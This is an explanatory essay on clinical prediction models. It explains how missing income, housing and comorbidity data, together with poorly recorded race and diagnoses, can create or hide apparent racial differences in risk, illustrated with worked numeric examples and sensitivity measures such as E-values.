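# Missing social and demographic data in clinical machine learning, and what race can and cannot show as a predictor

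## What clinical models predict, and what race and social variables record

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that the patient already has a disease, while a prognostic model estimates the probability of a future event, such as death or a return to hospital. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, and add that clinics routinely use very few published models.

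Developers often train clinical models on hospital records, which usually include the patient's race or ethnicity. These records seldom include income, schooling or housing (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024, *Bias in medical AI*), and their list of a patient's other illnesses may be incomplete. If a model trained on them predicts different risks for Black and White patients, or makes more errors for one group, its output may not show why. The difference could come from unrecorded circumstances, unequal care, errors in the record, or a real difference in how often the disease occurs.

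### From a patient's data to a risk

A woman about to have surgery for an ovarian tumour needs an advanced operation if the tumour is malignant, but a conservative one is enough if it is benign. A model named ADNEX estimates the probability of malignancy from her age, a blood marker, features of her ultrasound scan and the type of hospital. These are the model's inputs, or predictors. A predictor can be useful even if it does not cause the outcome, just as the blood marker does not cause the cancer.

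The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, here whether the tumour proved malignant. That is very nearly what the surgeon wants to know. Other labels match the health need they represent less closely. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that use a patient's medical costs to measure the need for care, which is inaccurate when different amounts are spent on equally sick people.

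*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports ADNEX's results for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Guidance often recommends a decision threshold of 10%, meaning a woman counts as high risk if her estimated risk is 10% or more. At that threshold, the women divide as follows.

| | Risk 10% or more | Risk below 10% | Total |
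|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumour | 414 | 20 | 434 |
| Benign tumour | 164 | 296 | 460 |

The model flags 414 of the 434 true cases, a sensitivity of 95%. It also wrongly flags 164 of the 460 non-cases, a false-positive rate of 36%. Both figures depend on the threshold as well as the model. A higher threshold would spare some women an unnecessary operation but miss more cancers.

Two other measures, discrimination and calibration, don't need a threshold. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients, usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. Random guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and ADNEX scored 0.91. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated,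 about one in five women with a predicted risk of 20% will turn out to have cancer. ADNEX did less well on calibration. It underestimated the risk on average, as there were 23% more cancers than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman would then come near the threshold for advanced surgery. This matters for comparisons between racial groups because a model may have the same AUC in two groups while underestimating the risk in one of them.

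### How race gets into a record

Recorded race or ethnicity is the social category in a patient's file. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) defines race as "a sociopolitical construct conceived to describe and categorize people hierarchically". In the same report, ethnicity refers to a shared national or regional background and a common cultural and historical experience, and ancestry refers to a person's line of descent. The three overlap, but recorded race does not measure ancestry.

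The race and ethnicity categories used in United States records come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets them for federal data. OMB (2024) calls the categories "sociopolitical constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. They have changed twice since the 1977 standard, which had four races and, separately, Hispanic or non-Hispanic origin (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026). In 1997 OMB split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two and made self-identification the preferred method. In 2024 it merged race and ethnicity into one question and added the category "Middle Eastern or North African". Federal agencies have until 2029 to comply. A patient of Lebanese descent who is listed as White in an old record may therefore be listed as Middle Eastern or North African in a new one.

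Wang (2026), in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, reports a proposal to stop asking about race in the census. The proposal would not change hospital records, but Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, relays a warning that losing the race data would make the denominators of birth, death and disease rates less reliable. Researchers need those rates to tell whether a group in a hospital's data is unusual.

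Hospitals collect race and ethnicity data more haphazardly than the standards suggest. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to collect these data and encourages, but does not require, the OMB categories (Hudson, van Staden and colleagues, 2026, *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*). Some patients fill in a form or answer a clerk's question, while in other places clerks have chosen a category by looking at the patient. The Department of Veterans Affairs health system relied on staff observation until 2003 (Sohn, Zhang and colleagues, 2006, *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*).

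How often recorded race matches a person's own answer depends on the group. The review *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* cites a US health survey in which observers agreed with 98% of people who called themselves White and 96% of those who called themselves Black, but with only 35% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander participants. Health records can be less accurate than survey observers. Hudson and colleagues cite a comparison of electronic records with patients' own answers, in which the records had a sensitivity of 70.9% for Black patients and 83.8% for Hispanic patients, meaning that they listed as Black about 71 of every 100 patients who called themselves Black. The records rarely listed patients as Black or Hispanic when the patients did not identify that way. People's own answers can also change. In repeated surveys several years apart, about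 4% of people who first identified as White later chose something else, as did about 20% of those who first identified as Hispanic.

### Why a social category can go with health

A social category can predict illness because society has treated people in the category differently. According to the National Academies, race itself does not cause differences in health, but living conditions, racism and discrimination do, through their effects on the body. Hudson and colleagues cite the example of access to doctors, where majority-Black US zip codes had 67% higher odds of being in an area with a shortage of primary care. If a model includes race but no measure of access, race can act as a proxy for some of that shortage, meaning that it carries information about an unrecorded variable.

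Skin pigmentation can affect medical devices that use light, and inherited variants matter in some illnesses. But human genetic variation is continuous and does not divide neatly into racial and ethnic categories, and the National Academies conclude that race and ethnicity are not suitable proxies for biological mechanisms. When ancestry or pigmentation matters, researchers can measure it instead of using race as a proxy.

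The unrecorded variables are mostly social determinants of health, the conditions in which people live. Healthy People 2030, the US government's set of public-health goals for the decade, groups them into five domains, which cover people's finances, their schooling, their medical care, the places where they live, and their social and community ties. Income belongs with finances and insurance with medical care, while housing can fall under more than one domain.

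Researchers who cannot find a patient's income or schooling in the record often use her address instead. Individual-level data describe the patient herself, while area-level data are averages for her postcode, census tract or county. Cross and colleagues list the zip code among the available stand-ins for socioeconomic status, and it is easy to obtain and nearly always on file. But using a zip code's average income assigns the same income to a surgeon and a hospital cleaner who both live there. A study that adjusts for this average still leaves part of the effect of personal income unadjusted for, and epidemiologists call the remaining distortion residual confounding.

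Comorbidity means the illnesses a patient has besides the one under study. If the woman with the ovarian tumour also has diabetes and heart failure, her chance of surviving the operation changes, whatever the tumour turns out to be. Models usually take comorbidity from diagnosis codes, and a code is available only if a doctor has seen the patient, made the diagnosis and entered it in a system that supplies the model's data. So recorded comorbidity, though it looks purely medical, depends partly on access to care.

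### Three uses of race, three questions

Researchers can use race as a model input, as a category for checking a model's errors, or as a variable in a study of causes. An objection to one use may not apply to another.

When a clinical model uses race as an input, a patient's race changes the result. One formula for kidney function raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, so a Black patient and a non-Black patient with the same blood test result, age and sex received different estimates.

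A subgroup audit measures a model's errors separately for groups of patients, whether or not the model uses group membership as an input. ADNEX does not take race as an input, but a hospital could still calculate its sensitivity, false-positive rate and calibration for each recorded racial group. Van Calster and colleagues did something similar with menopausal status. Collins and colleagues say that researchers should be expected to check performance by sex and by race or ethnic group, especially where the samples are large enough. Removing race from every formula is consistent with keeping it in every record, because an audit by race is impossible without it. Inaccurate records also weaken the audit. If many Black patients are recorded under other headings, the groups mix and a real gap in performance tends to look smaller than it is.

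In a study of causes, race is part of the question, such as how much of a racial difference in cancer survival comes from late diagnosis. The analyst then has to decide how each other variable relates to race and the outcome. A confounder is a common cause of two things, as age is of grey hair and heart disease. A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. If discrimination in hiring lowers a person's income and low income damages health, income is a mediator. If the analysis omits a cause of the outcome that is related to race, the estimate for race includes some of that cause's effect, an error called omitted-variable bias. The National Academies warn that researchers often record race to make sure a study includes everybody, then later interpret it as a cause.

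The three uses correspond to three questions: who is at risk, why, and what should be done. ADNEX can be used to answer only the first. A predicted risk of 12% does not explain why a woman's tumour might be malignant, and it does not by itself determine which operation she should have. That choice also depends on how she and her surgeon weigh the possible mistakes. A 10% threshold for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer properly treated. When asked about ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

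Net benefit weighs true positives against false positives. It is the proportion of true positives minus a discounted proportion of false positives, TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t), where n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. For ADNEX at 10%, this is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.44. Giving all 894 women the advanced operation would yield 0.43. At this threshold, a model with an AUC of 0.91 is therefore only slightly better than no model, and Van Calster and colleagues accordingly reject the inference that a model with good discrimination and calibration should guide surgery.

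The three questions are easily confused when the predictor is race. A calculator for women who had had a caesarean section gave Black and Hispanic women a lower predicted chance of a successful vaginal birth. Even if the prediction matched past frequencies, it did not show whether the cause was the women's health or their care. Yet Were and colleagues describe how the lower number discouraged attempts at vaginal birth and made another caesarean more likely.

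### How race entered clinical formulas

*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces race adjustment in medicine to the spirometer, a mid-nineteenth-century device for measuring lung capacity. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, used it to report that enslaved Black Americans had about 20% lower lung function than free White Americans, and presented the gap as evidence that they were fit for slavery. The mathematician Kelly Miller and other Black scholars attacked such reasoning, to little effect. A 1974 study of asbestos workers found a 13% difference in lung function between Black and White men but did not properly account for their living conditions. Manufacturers built modified versions of that figure into spirometers worldwide. By the end of the century, race adjustments also influenced decisions in kidney care,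 heart care and childbirth. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* that a commercial algorithm understated Black patients' needs, even though race was not an input, because it was trained to predict health care costs. A year later, Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones described race-adjusted tools from across medicine in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and questioned their justification. The pandemic's unequal toll and the murder of George Floyd brought the criticism wider attention, and by 2021 obstetricians and nephrologists had begun to remove race from their formulas. Other groups urged caution, arguing that race was a strong predictor and that removing it could worsen predictions for some of the patients the change was meant to help.

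## How a missing variable creates or hides a difference between groups

The dispute over keeping or removing race is partly about what a race term in a formula represents. A missing variable can produce such a term even when race makes no difference to risk, and it can also hide a real difference. This is easier to see with invented numbers than with real data, because the true answer is known.

### A gap made entirely of income

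Imagine two groups of patients, A and B, that differ only in the share of people with a low income. In both groups, 10% of people without a low income develop a certain disease within ten years, compared with 20% of people with a low income. Two patients with the same income therefore face the same risk, whichever group they belong to.

| | Share with low income | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
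| Group A | 20% | 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 20% | 12% |
| Group B | 60% | 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 20% | 16% |

A model that includes each patient's group but not their income will predict a risk four percentage points higher for every patient in B than for every patient in A, even though the entire difference comes from income.

The same reasoning works for any linear model. Write the outcome as

Y = α + βG + γU + ε

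where G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, U is the omitted variable, and ε is variation unrelated to either. The coefficient β is the difference between the groups at the same value of U, and γ is the effect of U on the outcome. A model without U can only compare the two group averages, which are α + γU_A in group A and α + β + γU_B in group B, where U_A and U_B are the average values of U. Subtracting one from the other gives

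apparent group effect = β + γ(U_B − U_A)

The last term is the omitted-variable bias, which is the omitted variable's effect multiplied by the gap in that variable between the groups. In the example, β is 0, γ is 0.10 and the gap in low income is 0.40, so the apparent effect is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or four points. If the model also includes other predictors, the relevant gap is the one that remains between A and B patients who match on those predictors.

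The bias from leaving out a variable is the variable's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in its average between the groups, so the bias is zero if either is zero. A gene that doubles the risk of the disease but is equally common in both groups creates no gap between them. The bias can also be negative and hide a difference. Suppose group B's risk is four percentage points higher than group A's at every age, but group B is younger, which lowers its average risk by four points. A model without age would show no difference between the groups.

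Averages are sufficient for a linear model, but a threshold-based decision can produce different rates in two groups with the same average. Kaufman (2008), in *Epidemiologic analysis of racial/ethnic disparities*, takes this point from the economist James Heckman. Suppose a hospital admits anyone whose severity score is above 2. Scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1.0 in group A and 1.2 in group B. The hospital will admit about 2.3% of group A and 4.8% of group B, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. An analyst who can't see the scores could easily mistake this difference for unequal treatment.

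### Income recorded badly

Suppose the hospital adds a low-income flag to its records. The flag correctly marks 70% of low-income patients and wrongly marks 10% of the others, at the same rates in both groups. With 1,000 patients in each group, the results are as follows.

| | Patients | Of whom low income | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, group A | 220 | 140 (64%) | 16.4% |
| Flagged, group B | 460 | 420 (91%) | 19.1% |
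| Unflagged, group A | 780 | 60 (8%) | 10.8% |
| Unflagged, group B | 540 | 180 (33%) | 13.3% |

A gap of about 2.8 points remains among flagged patients and 2.6 points among unflagged ones. Adjusting for the flag removes only about a third of the original four-point gap, although income accounts for all of it. Because low income is more common in group B, patients in that group are more likely to have low incomes than other patients with the same flag status. The remaining gap is residual confounding, and a researcher who reported that it "persisted after adjustment for income" would be reporting an effect of the flag's errors.

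Kaufman, Cooper and McGee (1997), in *Socioeconomic Status and Health in Blacks and Whites*, identify four sources of the problem. Researchers cut a continuous measure such as income into a few categories, measure it with error, or use an area's average in place of each person's value. The fourth source is incommensurate indicators, which means that the same value represents different circumstances in the two groups. Income is a likely example. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, cites work finding that inheritances and transfers within families contribute more to the racial wealth gap in the United States than education and income do. A Black and a White household with equal salaries may therefore have very different savings when someone falls ill.

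Using simulations and published examples, Kaufman and colleagues show that residual confounding biases interpretation towards finding an independent effect of race. They conclude that researchers who adjust for socioeconomic status are generally not justified in attributing the remaining difference to genes. *The impact of residual and unmeasured confounding in epidemiologic studies* (2007) cautions that the direction of the error is generally less predictable. In the invented example, the remaining gap has the same sign as the original because only one variable is missing and the flag is equally bad in both groups. A flag that worked much better in one group, or several missing variables with opposing effects, could leave a gap of either sign.

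Kaufman criticises at length a 2001 study that used a flag of this kind. Derek Exner and colleagues re-analysed two trials of the heart-failure drug enalapril, comparing Black patients with White patients matched on age, sex and a few clinical measures. In the year before enrolment, 37% of the Black patients and 24% of the matched White patients had experienced financial distress. The researchers adjusted for distress as a yes-or-no variable. This would have removed its influence only if Black and White patients who answered yes had suffered similar hardship, and Kaufman sees no basis for believing they had.

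Some group differences do support a biological explanation. In 2001 the melanoma rate in the United States was 21.5 per 100,000 among White men and 1.1 among Black men, and Kaufman accepts that skin colour explains nearly all of the difference. Black and White Americans get roughly similar exposure to ultraviolet light, so no missing environmental variable could plausibly produce a twentyfold difference. He reasons similarly about the incidence of cystic fibrosis, where one mutation is enough to cause the disease and the environment hardly matters. Deaths from cystic fibrosis also depend on money and medical care, which affect how long a patient lives. Diabetes, hypertension and most of the other conditions that clinical models predict are more like deaths from cystic fibrosis, because they have many causes that differ between racial groups.

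### Diagnoses that reverse a difference

The outcome itself may be badly recorded. Suppose that 15% of group A and 20% of group B have an illness, but doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in A and only 50% of those in B. The records will show the illness in 12% of A (0.15 × 0.80) and 10% of B (0.20 × 0.50), so the sicker group will appear healthier. If doctors diagnosed 60% of the cases in B, the records would show 12% in both groups and the difference would vanish.

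A model trained on these records will predict 12% and 10%. The usual checks won't expose the mistake, because the test data contain the same missed diagnoses as the training data, so the model will look perfectly calibrated in both groups. Better social data won't fix this, because a model given everybody's income would still predict who gets a diagnosis instead of who is ill. Removing race won't fix it either where other inputs carry the same information. Horsfall and colleagues note that models can inherit underdiagnosis from health records, and that insurance status and patterns of comorbidity can act as proxies when race is absent.

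Correcting the error requires information from outside the records, such as a survey that tests everyone. The recorded ratio between the groups equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their diagnosis rates. Here the recorded ratio of B to A is 10/12, or 0.83, and the ratio of their diagnosis rates is 50/80, or 0.625. Dividing 0.83 by 0.625 gives 1.33, which is the true ratio of 20% to 15%.

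The enalapril study shows how a poorly chosen outcome and a missing variable can together create an apparent difference between groups. It reported that the drug cut hospital admissions for heart failure by 49% among White patients but by only 14% among Black patients, and suggested that doctors might need to tailor treatment to race. But 30% of the Black patients went to hospital for heart failure, compared with 19% of the matched White patients, and Kaufman points out that a percentage reduction tends to look smaller in a sicker group. Suppose enalapril keeps 10 of every 100 patients out of hospital in both groups, but another 10 in the first group and another 30 in the second will be admitted with or without it. The drug then cuts admissions from 20 to 10 in the first group, a reduction of 50%, and from 40 to 30 in the second, a reduction of 25%, even though the benefit per 100 patients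 is the same.

Kaufman names two missing variables that could put more people in the second position. Many admissions for heart failure follow a build-up of fluid, which patients can often prevent by weighing themselves regularly and adjusting their diuretics. Social support and good communication with doctors make this easier, but the trials measured neither. The doctors who decided on admission also knew each patient's race. The study found no racial difference in the drug's effect on death, an outcome that depends less on a doctor's judgement than admission does. It analysed no genes, but later papers cited it as evidence of genetic differences in response to treatment.

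### Income as a confounder and as a mediator

So far this section has treated income as a nuisance that good data would remove, which is right if income is a confounder, a common cause of group membership and disease. But a person's adult income can't cause their race. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, a review, quotes Kaufman and Cooper's argument that in a racially stratified society a person's measured social, physiological and psychological status all come after their race. Low income is a mediator if discrimination in hiring keeps people in group B poor and poverty makes them ill.

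Education and comorbidity are often mediators too. Segregated housing can determine which school a child attends, and a poor school can limit how much she later earns and how well she understands her health. If her neighbourhood has few doctors, her high blood pressure may go untreated until it damages her kidneys. If a study of racial differences in survival adjusts for kidney disease, its estimate will then exclude some of the harm it was meant to measure.

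Adjusting for a mediator changes the question being answered, which isn't a mistake in itself. The first example gives three correct answers from the same data.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much more often do people in group B fall ill? | 4 points |
| How much more often do they fall ill than people in group A with the same income? | 0 points |
| How much of the gap operates through income? | 4 points |

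VanderWeele (2016) describes the standard calculation. The researcher fits one model without the mediator and another with it. The group coefficient in the model with the mediator is the direct effect, and the fall in the coefficient between the two models is the indirect effect. Here the coefficient falls from 4 to 0, so the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 4. With the faulty flag, the coefficient would fall only to about 2.7, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that most of the difference did not operate through income.

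*Types of predictor variables*, a chapter of a regression textbook, warns that researchers who control for socioeconomic status when it is a mediator will underestimate a racial or ethnic disparity, or even conclude that there isn't one. In the chapter's example, Yehia and colleagues adjusted for a number of demographic variables in 2020 and concluded that race and ethnicity were not associated with dying of covid-19. Katikireddi and colleagues objected in 2021 that the conclusion was wrong because of this adjustment.

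Whether socioeconomic position acts as a confounder or a mediator also depends on when in a person's life it is measured. The review on race and socioeconomic position notes that a family's position at a child's birth may be a confounder, since earlier history shaped both that position and the child's racial status. The same person's income at 45 is more likely to be a mediator. Tolbert questions whether causation runs in only one direction. On the social constructionist view he examines, wealth and neighbourhood also help to form and maintain racial categories. If that is right, no choice of variables makes income purely a confounder or purely a mediator.

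### What a race coefficient can mean

A regression coefficient for an experimental drug is naturally read as an estimate of what would happen if doctors gave the drug to patients who are not taking it. Nobody can change a patient's race in the same way. In *Rejoinder*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) defend a causal reading based on changing socioeconomic conditions instead. An adjusted race coefficient then estimates how much of the inequality would remain if the groups had the same distribution of, for example, income. Its meaning depends on whether the adjustment is for conditions early or later in life. Adjusting for parents' income estimates the inequality that would remain if the groups started out equal in childhood, while adjusting for income at 45 estimates what would remain if they were equal at that age, whatever happened before.

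This reading is useful because governments can change incomes. Besides a model that includes race and income, it requires that income be measured accurately and that its estimated effect be causal. If poor people fall ill because of something else that accompanies poverty, equalising incomes will not close the gap.

Readers often give a causal interpretation to every number in a regression table. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) names this habit after the table in which medical papers usually print their adjusted results. Its example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, adjusted for smoking and age. In the paper's diagram, smoking affects stroke directly and also affects the chance of HIV infection. The table therefore lists the total effect of HIV alongside only the part of smoking's effect that does not pass through HIV.

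If an unmeasured factor influences both smoking and stroke, the HIV coefficient is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only route by which that factor could distort it. But the smoking coefficient includes some of the factor's effect, and the age coefficient is also wrong. Age and the unmeasured factor both affect smoking, so comparing people with the same smoking habits creates an association between age and the factor that does not exist in the whole population.

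Adjusting for income can make a model understate a health difference between racial groups if the model lacks data on childhood illness. Suppose that childhood illness lowers adult income and raises the risk of later disease, and that discrimination lowers incomes in group B. Some low-income people in B are poor because of discrimination, while low-income people in A are more likely to be poor because they were sick as children. Among patients with equally low incomes, a larger share of group A will therefore have a history of childhood illness. Group B will look healthier by comparison, and the race coefficient will understate the effect of any other disadvantages B faces. A more accurate record of income would not help, but a record of childhood illness would.

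These difficulties are greatest when race was not the subject of the study. An analyst building a model to predict stroke usually chooses variables that improve the prediction, without asking whether each one confounds or mediates the effect of race. The resulting race coefficient is a mixture, and there is no general rule for working out what it contains.

### Race as a bundle of elements

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that only something an experimenter could in principle manipulate can be a cause, which would exclude race. In their lecture *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) list this as one of three problems with estimating an effect of race. The other two are that nearly everything researchers could adjust for comes after race, and that racial categories are unstable.

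In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) propose dividing race into elements and studying those. Their suggested elements include skin colour, dialect, wealth, neighbourhood, diet, religion, genetic factors and region of ancestry. Some of these can change without changing how society sees a person's race.

One of their two research designs exposes people to a racial cue and measures the response. Kaufman describes an early medical example. In 1988, Loring and Powell sent psychiatrists written cases that differed only in the patient's stated race and sex. The 290 who replied diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia much more often when the patient was Black, especially a Black man. Unrecorded patient characteristics cannot explain the result, because the patients were fictional and had only the characteristics written in the cases. The other design compares people of the same racial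 group who differ in one element of race. A study could compare lighter- and darker-skinned people who all identify as Black, or poor and rich neighbourhoods with mostly Black residents.

If the race term in a clinical model stands for a combination of wealth, neighbourhood, access to care and ancestry, developers can try to measure those things and include them separately. Each would have a clearer meaning than race, and doctors or governments could act on some of them.

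Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, doubt that the elements of race can be separated so easily. They criticize experiments in which researchers vary a racial cue and claim to hold everything else constant. They cite studies in which names common among Black Americans led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records, and others in which observers were more likely to see a person as White if he wore high-status clothes. On their account, perceiving someone's race partly consists in perceiving such things. If so, an experimenter who holds perceived class constant removes part of what race means in that society and must justify doing so. They do not oppose experiments on discrimination, but they think researchers must first say what race is and what fair treatment would be.

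This objection affects how to interpret an experiment more than whether it found something. If doctors give less pain relief to a patient described as Black than to a patient whose case is otherwise identical, the first patient has grounds for complaint, whatever the doctors believed. The objection is stronger against the idea of a pure race effect that remains after subtracting every other element.

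Tolbert makes a related criticism by comparing race to total cholesterol. Researchers once studied how total cholesterol affects heart disease, but the total combines LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. The effect of changing the total by a given amount is ambiguous because it depends on the mix. He argues that race also combines components that can have different effects. The category "Black" in United States data includes both recent Nigerian immigrants, who are often highly educated, and descendants of people enslaved in America. Researchers may be able to learn the effects of wealth or ancestry, but those are not effects of race itself, on which Tolbert recommends withholding judgement.

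He also points to a shortage of comparable people. To estimate what difference race makes at a given level of wealth, a researcher needs members of both groups at that level. Extreme segregation can leave almost no Black patients in the richest areas, or almost no White patients in the poorest. A regression will still produce an estimate for those areas, but only by extrapolating from people who live elsewhere.

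### Why flexible models do not escape

Leaving out income also limits machine learning models that can fit curves and interactions a linear model would miss. Even with unlimited data on group membership alone, the best such a model can do in the first example is predict 12% for A and 16% for B, as the linear model does. If it also has the patient's postcode and type of insurance, it may reconstruct some of the missing income from them, and the difference it attributes to group will shrink. The size of the reduction depends on how closely postcode and insurance track income. Westreich and Greenland observe that "black-box" methods can fit the data better but don't produce coefficients that are easy to interpret, which makes the mixture of group and income differences harder to see.

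Analysts often use importance scores to see how such a model makes its predictions. SHAP, a widely used method, takes the difference between one patient's predicted risk and the average risk and divides it among the model's inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when the patient's actual value for that input replaces values typical of the whole population.

In a population with equal numbers of A and B patients, a model that has learned the four risks in the example with the faulty income flag predicts an average risk of 14%. It predicts a risk of 19.1% for a flagged patient in group B. Of the 5.1 percentage points above the average, the common version of SHAP, which varies the inputs independently, attributes 3.8 to the flag and 1.3 to group membership. This accurately describes the model, which does give higher risks to B patients, but it is false as a description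 of the disease because group membership has no effect on it. Refining the score cannot correct this, because the score is calculated from the model, which never had the true incomes.

The model's predictions may still be good. In the first example, 16% of group B falls ill, so a model that predicts 16% for those patients is well calibrated for the group. A model with neither income nor race would predict 14% for everyone, which is two percentage points too high for group A and two too low for group B. Including race therefore helps predict who is at risk when income is missing, even though omitted-variable bias distorts the estimate of race's causal effect. This is the main argument for keeping race in a formula when nothing better is available.

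Income would predict risk better than race. With equal-sized groups, a model that uses income alone has an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.54 for a model that uses race alone. Adding race to the income model would not improve it. The group averages also hide the race model's large errors for individuals. It predicts a 16% risk for a group B patient with a good income, whose true risk is 10%, and a 12% risk for a poor group A patient, whose true risk is 20%. If treatment starts at a predicted risk of 15%, the richer patient will get it and the poorer one won't.

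The race model may also be inaccurate elsewhere, because a predictor that stands in for a cause works only as long as the relationship between them holds. Suppose a second city has the same disease and the same effect of income, but only 20% of its group B residents are poor. Their true risk is 12%, but the race model would still predict 16%. The income model would need no correction.

### How strong a missing variable would have to be

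Researchers who lack a variable can still calculate how influential it would need to be to account for a gap. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, does this for a ratio of risks. It starts from a limit on how much one missing variable can distort such a ratio. If the variable multiplies the risk of disease by a, and is b times as common in one group as in the other, it can create an apparent ratio of at most

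(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b equal and solving for the observed ratio, RR, gives the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the first example, the ratio is 16/12, or 1.33, and the E-value is 1.33 + √(1.33 × 0.33) = 2.0. A missing variable that doubled the risk and was twice as common in group B could just produce the whole gap. Low income doubles the risk and is three times as common in B, so it could create a ratio of up to (2 × 3)/(2 + 3 − 1) = 1.5, more than the 1.33 observed.

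In the enalapril trials, the risk of death was 1.25 times as high for Black patients as for matched White patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.44. The same calculation gives an E-value of 1.81, or 1.40 for the lower end of the interval. Many social variables are at least that unequal between Black and White Americans, so the E-value does not rule out a social explanation. But it is a minimum, and a particular variable may need to be much stronger. Financial distress, which affected 37% of the Black group and 24% of the White group, would have to multiply the risk of death by about 4.6 to produce a ratio of 1.25 on its own. An effect that large is hard to attribute to one variable, but it is more plausible for several hardships that occur together.

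For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett proposed a similar summary in 2020, the robustness value. It uses partial R², the share of the remaining variation that a variable accounts for after the other predictors are included. A robustness value of 10% means that a missing variable could reduce the estimate to zero if it accounted for 10% of the remaining variation in both the exposure and the outcome. A variable that accounts for less of one must account for more of the other (*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, 2026). This percentage is hard to judge on its own, so analysts often compare it with the strength of a variable they have recorded. In an example from *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a missing variable twice as strong as the recorded variable for being female would not overturn the result. The developer of a clinical model that lacks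 income data could ask whether income is likely to matter more than age or smoking.

This method is harder to apply to some missing variables. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) uses discrimination as an example. If the variable is whether a person has suffered discrimination, an analyst can state how common it is and how much it changes the outcome. But if the variable is the intensity of discrimination, both numbers depend on an arbitrary scale, and even an expert may not know whether a given value is large. The paper suggests standardising the variable.

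When a plausible mediator exceeds the E-value, the racial gap could arise through that mediator, which would not make the gap unreal. The calculation assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, so it doesn't account for diagnoses that doctors missed. It also can't show whether a strong enough variable exists. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that the data alone cannot refute even the assumption that the omitted-variable bias is zero. To judge how large the bias might be, researchers need outside evidence of how income, housing or access to care differs between the groups and how much each affects the disease.

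## What health records leave out, and for whom

Hospital records often have places to record a patient's social circumstances, but clinicians may leave them blank. *Characterizing emergency clinician engagement with social drivers of health data* (2026) describes four such places in the records of UCSF Health in San Francisco. Clinicians can use standard questions on housing, transport and money, enter diagnosis codes for social problems, or write a free-text social history. Social workers also write notes, but only about the patients they see. The emergency department had no official routine for recording social information.

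### Social data in records

The diagnosis codes are the easiest of these for a model to use. They are called Z codes, came into use in the United States in October 2015, and cover problems such as homelessness. *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025) cites an estimate that they appear in 1.4% of health care encounters. Insurers do not pay clinicians directly for entering them, although a Z code can justify billing an outpatient visit as more complex.

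Codes for social problems are rare even where hardship is likely to be common. In *Use of Social Determinants of Health Z-Codes in Hand Trauma Patients* (2026), 1.7% of patients had a documented social problem. Among the roughly 143,000 patients who lived in areas of high social vulnerability, the share was only 2.4%. The Department of Veterans Affairs records such codes more often. In *Social Determinants of Health ICD-10 Code Use* (2025), 28.8% of 13,523 veterans in a drug trial received at least one social code in six years. The share with a code in a given year rose from 6.9% to 10.3%.

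A model that treats a missing code as an absence of hardship will therefore misclassify most poor patients. Z codes identify far fewer of these patients than the invented low-income flag did, and adjusting for that flag removed only a third of the gap. Clinicians may also enter Z codes more readily for some groups than for others. In the hand-trauma data, Black patients made up 18.3% of patients with a code and 11.9% of those without, which could mean that Black patients faced more hardship, that staff asked them about it more often, or both.

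Starting in January 2024, US hospitals had to report how many patients they screened for certain social needs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal insurance programmes, dropped this requirement in its 2025 hospital payment rule.

Researchers can use surveys to test how well the rest of a health record predicts the social information it leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026) reviews 17 studies, including one by Grant and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Grant's team trained a model on the records of 11,999 adults with at least two chronic conditions to predict who would report food insecurity, financial distress or unstable housing. The model had an AUC of 0.68, so ordinary records evidently contain some information about hardship, but too little to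 replace asking the patient.

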